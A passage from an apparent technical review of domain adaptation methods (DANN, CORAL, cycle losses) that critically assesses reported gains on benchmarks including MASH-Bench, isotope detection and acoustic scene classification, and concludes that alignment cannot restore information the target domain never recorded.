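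Despite the name "information-preserving", the loss cannot ensure that translation keeps each parameter matched to the right measurements. As with CyCADA's cycle loss, the translation could swap slow and fast pendulums and the round trip could still recover every simulated measurement, but the model would then predict the wrong frequency for each real pendulum. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on correct matching. A separate penalty on needless changes and the smoothness of ordinary networks make such a swap less likely, but neither rules it out.

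### When the target lacks the informative features

In August 2026, Sharma and Sharma reported a much harder case in *MASH-Bench*. They combined four American databases of mass shootings and trained models to sort incidents into four levels of severity, defined by the number of victims. The inputs describe the circumstances, such as the type of place. They trained each model on three databases and tested it on the fourth. The largest database, the Gun Violence Archive, has 6,162 incidents, but five of the input fields are "unknown" for all of them.

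With that archive as the target, boosted decision trees found none of the incidents in the most severe class. Neither CORAL nor importance weighting changed this. DANN found 28% on average and 47% in its best configuration. According to the abstract, the average gain is statistically significant.

The recall figures are misleading on their own. The archive has only 2 or 11 top-class incidents, depending on the definition. DANN's average precision was 0.0019, about one correct alarm in 500, while picking incidents at random would give a precision of 0.0018 under the broader definition. Sharma and Sharma acknowledge that DANN reaches high recall by flagging most of the archive, but still say that it partly restores the ranking of incidents.

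Their control experiment suggests a simpler explanation. When they removed the five missing fields from every database and retrained the decision trees without adaptation, recall on the archive rose to 75% with a precision of 0.002, because the trees put nearly everything in the top class. Alignment can't restore information that the target never recorded, and DANN may also have overused the top class, to a lesser degree. DANN also used a neural network in place of the trees, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discriminator.

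### What the successful cases share

The clearest gains in these studies came where an instrument or a simulator had altered a signal whose informative part was present in both domains. An isotope emits at the same energies whichever detector records it, and a cheaper microphone still picks up the sounds of a park. In the classification tasks with the largest gains, the source-only model was also right on more than half of the target examples. It identified about 77% of the isotopes, and the two pretrained sound networks classified 57% and 64% of the scenes correctly. The small sound network started at 25%, and DANN made it worse for two devices. DANN had also failed from MNIST to SVHN, where the starting accuracy was similar.

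This is an inference from a few studies with different designs, none of which varied these conditions one at a time. The conditions also don't seem to be sufficient. Tissue images from a new hospital meet them well, yet DANN improved results on such images in RLSbench and worsened them in WILDS. Pretraining matters to the extent that it has already removed the difference between domains. It seems to have done so for product reviews, where BERT did not require adversarial training, but not for recording devices, where PaSST was still 20 points short after pretraining on two million sound clips.
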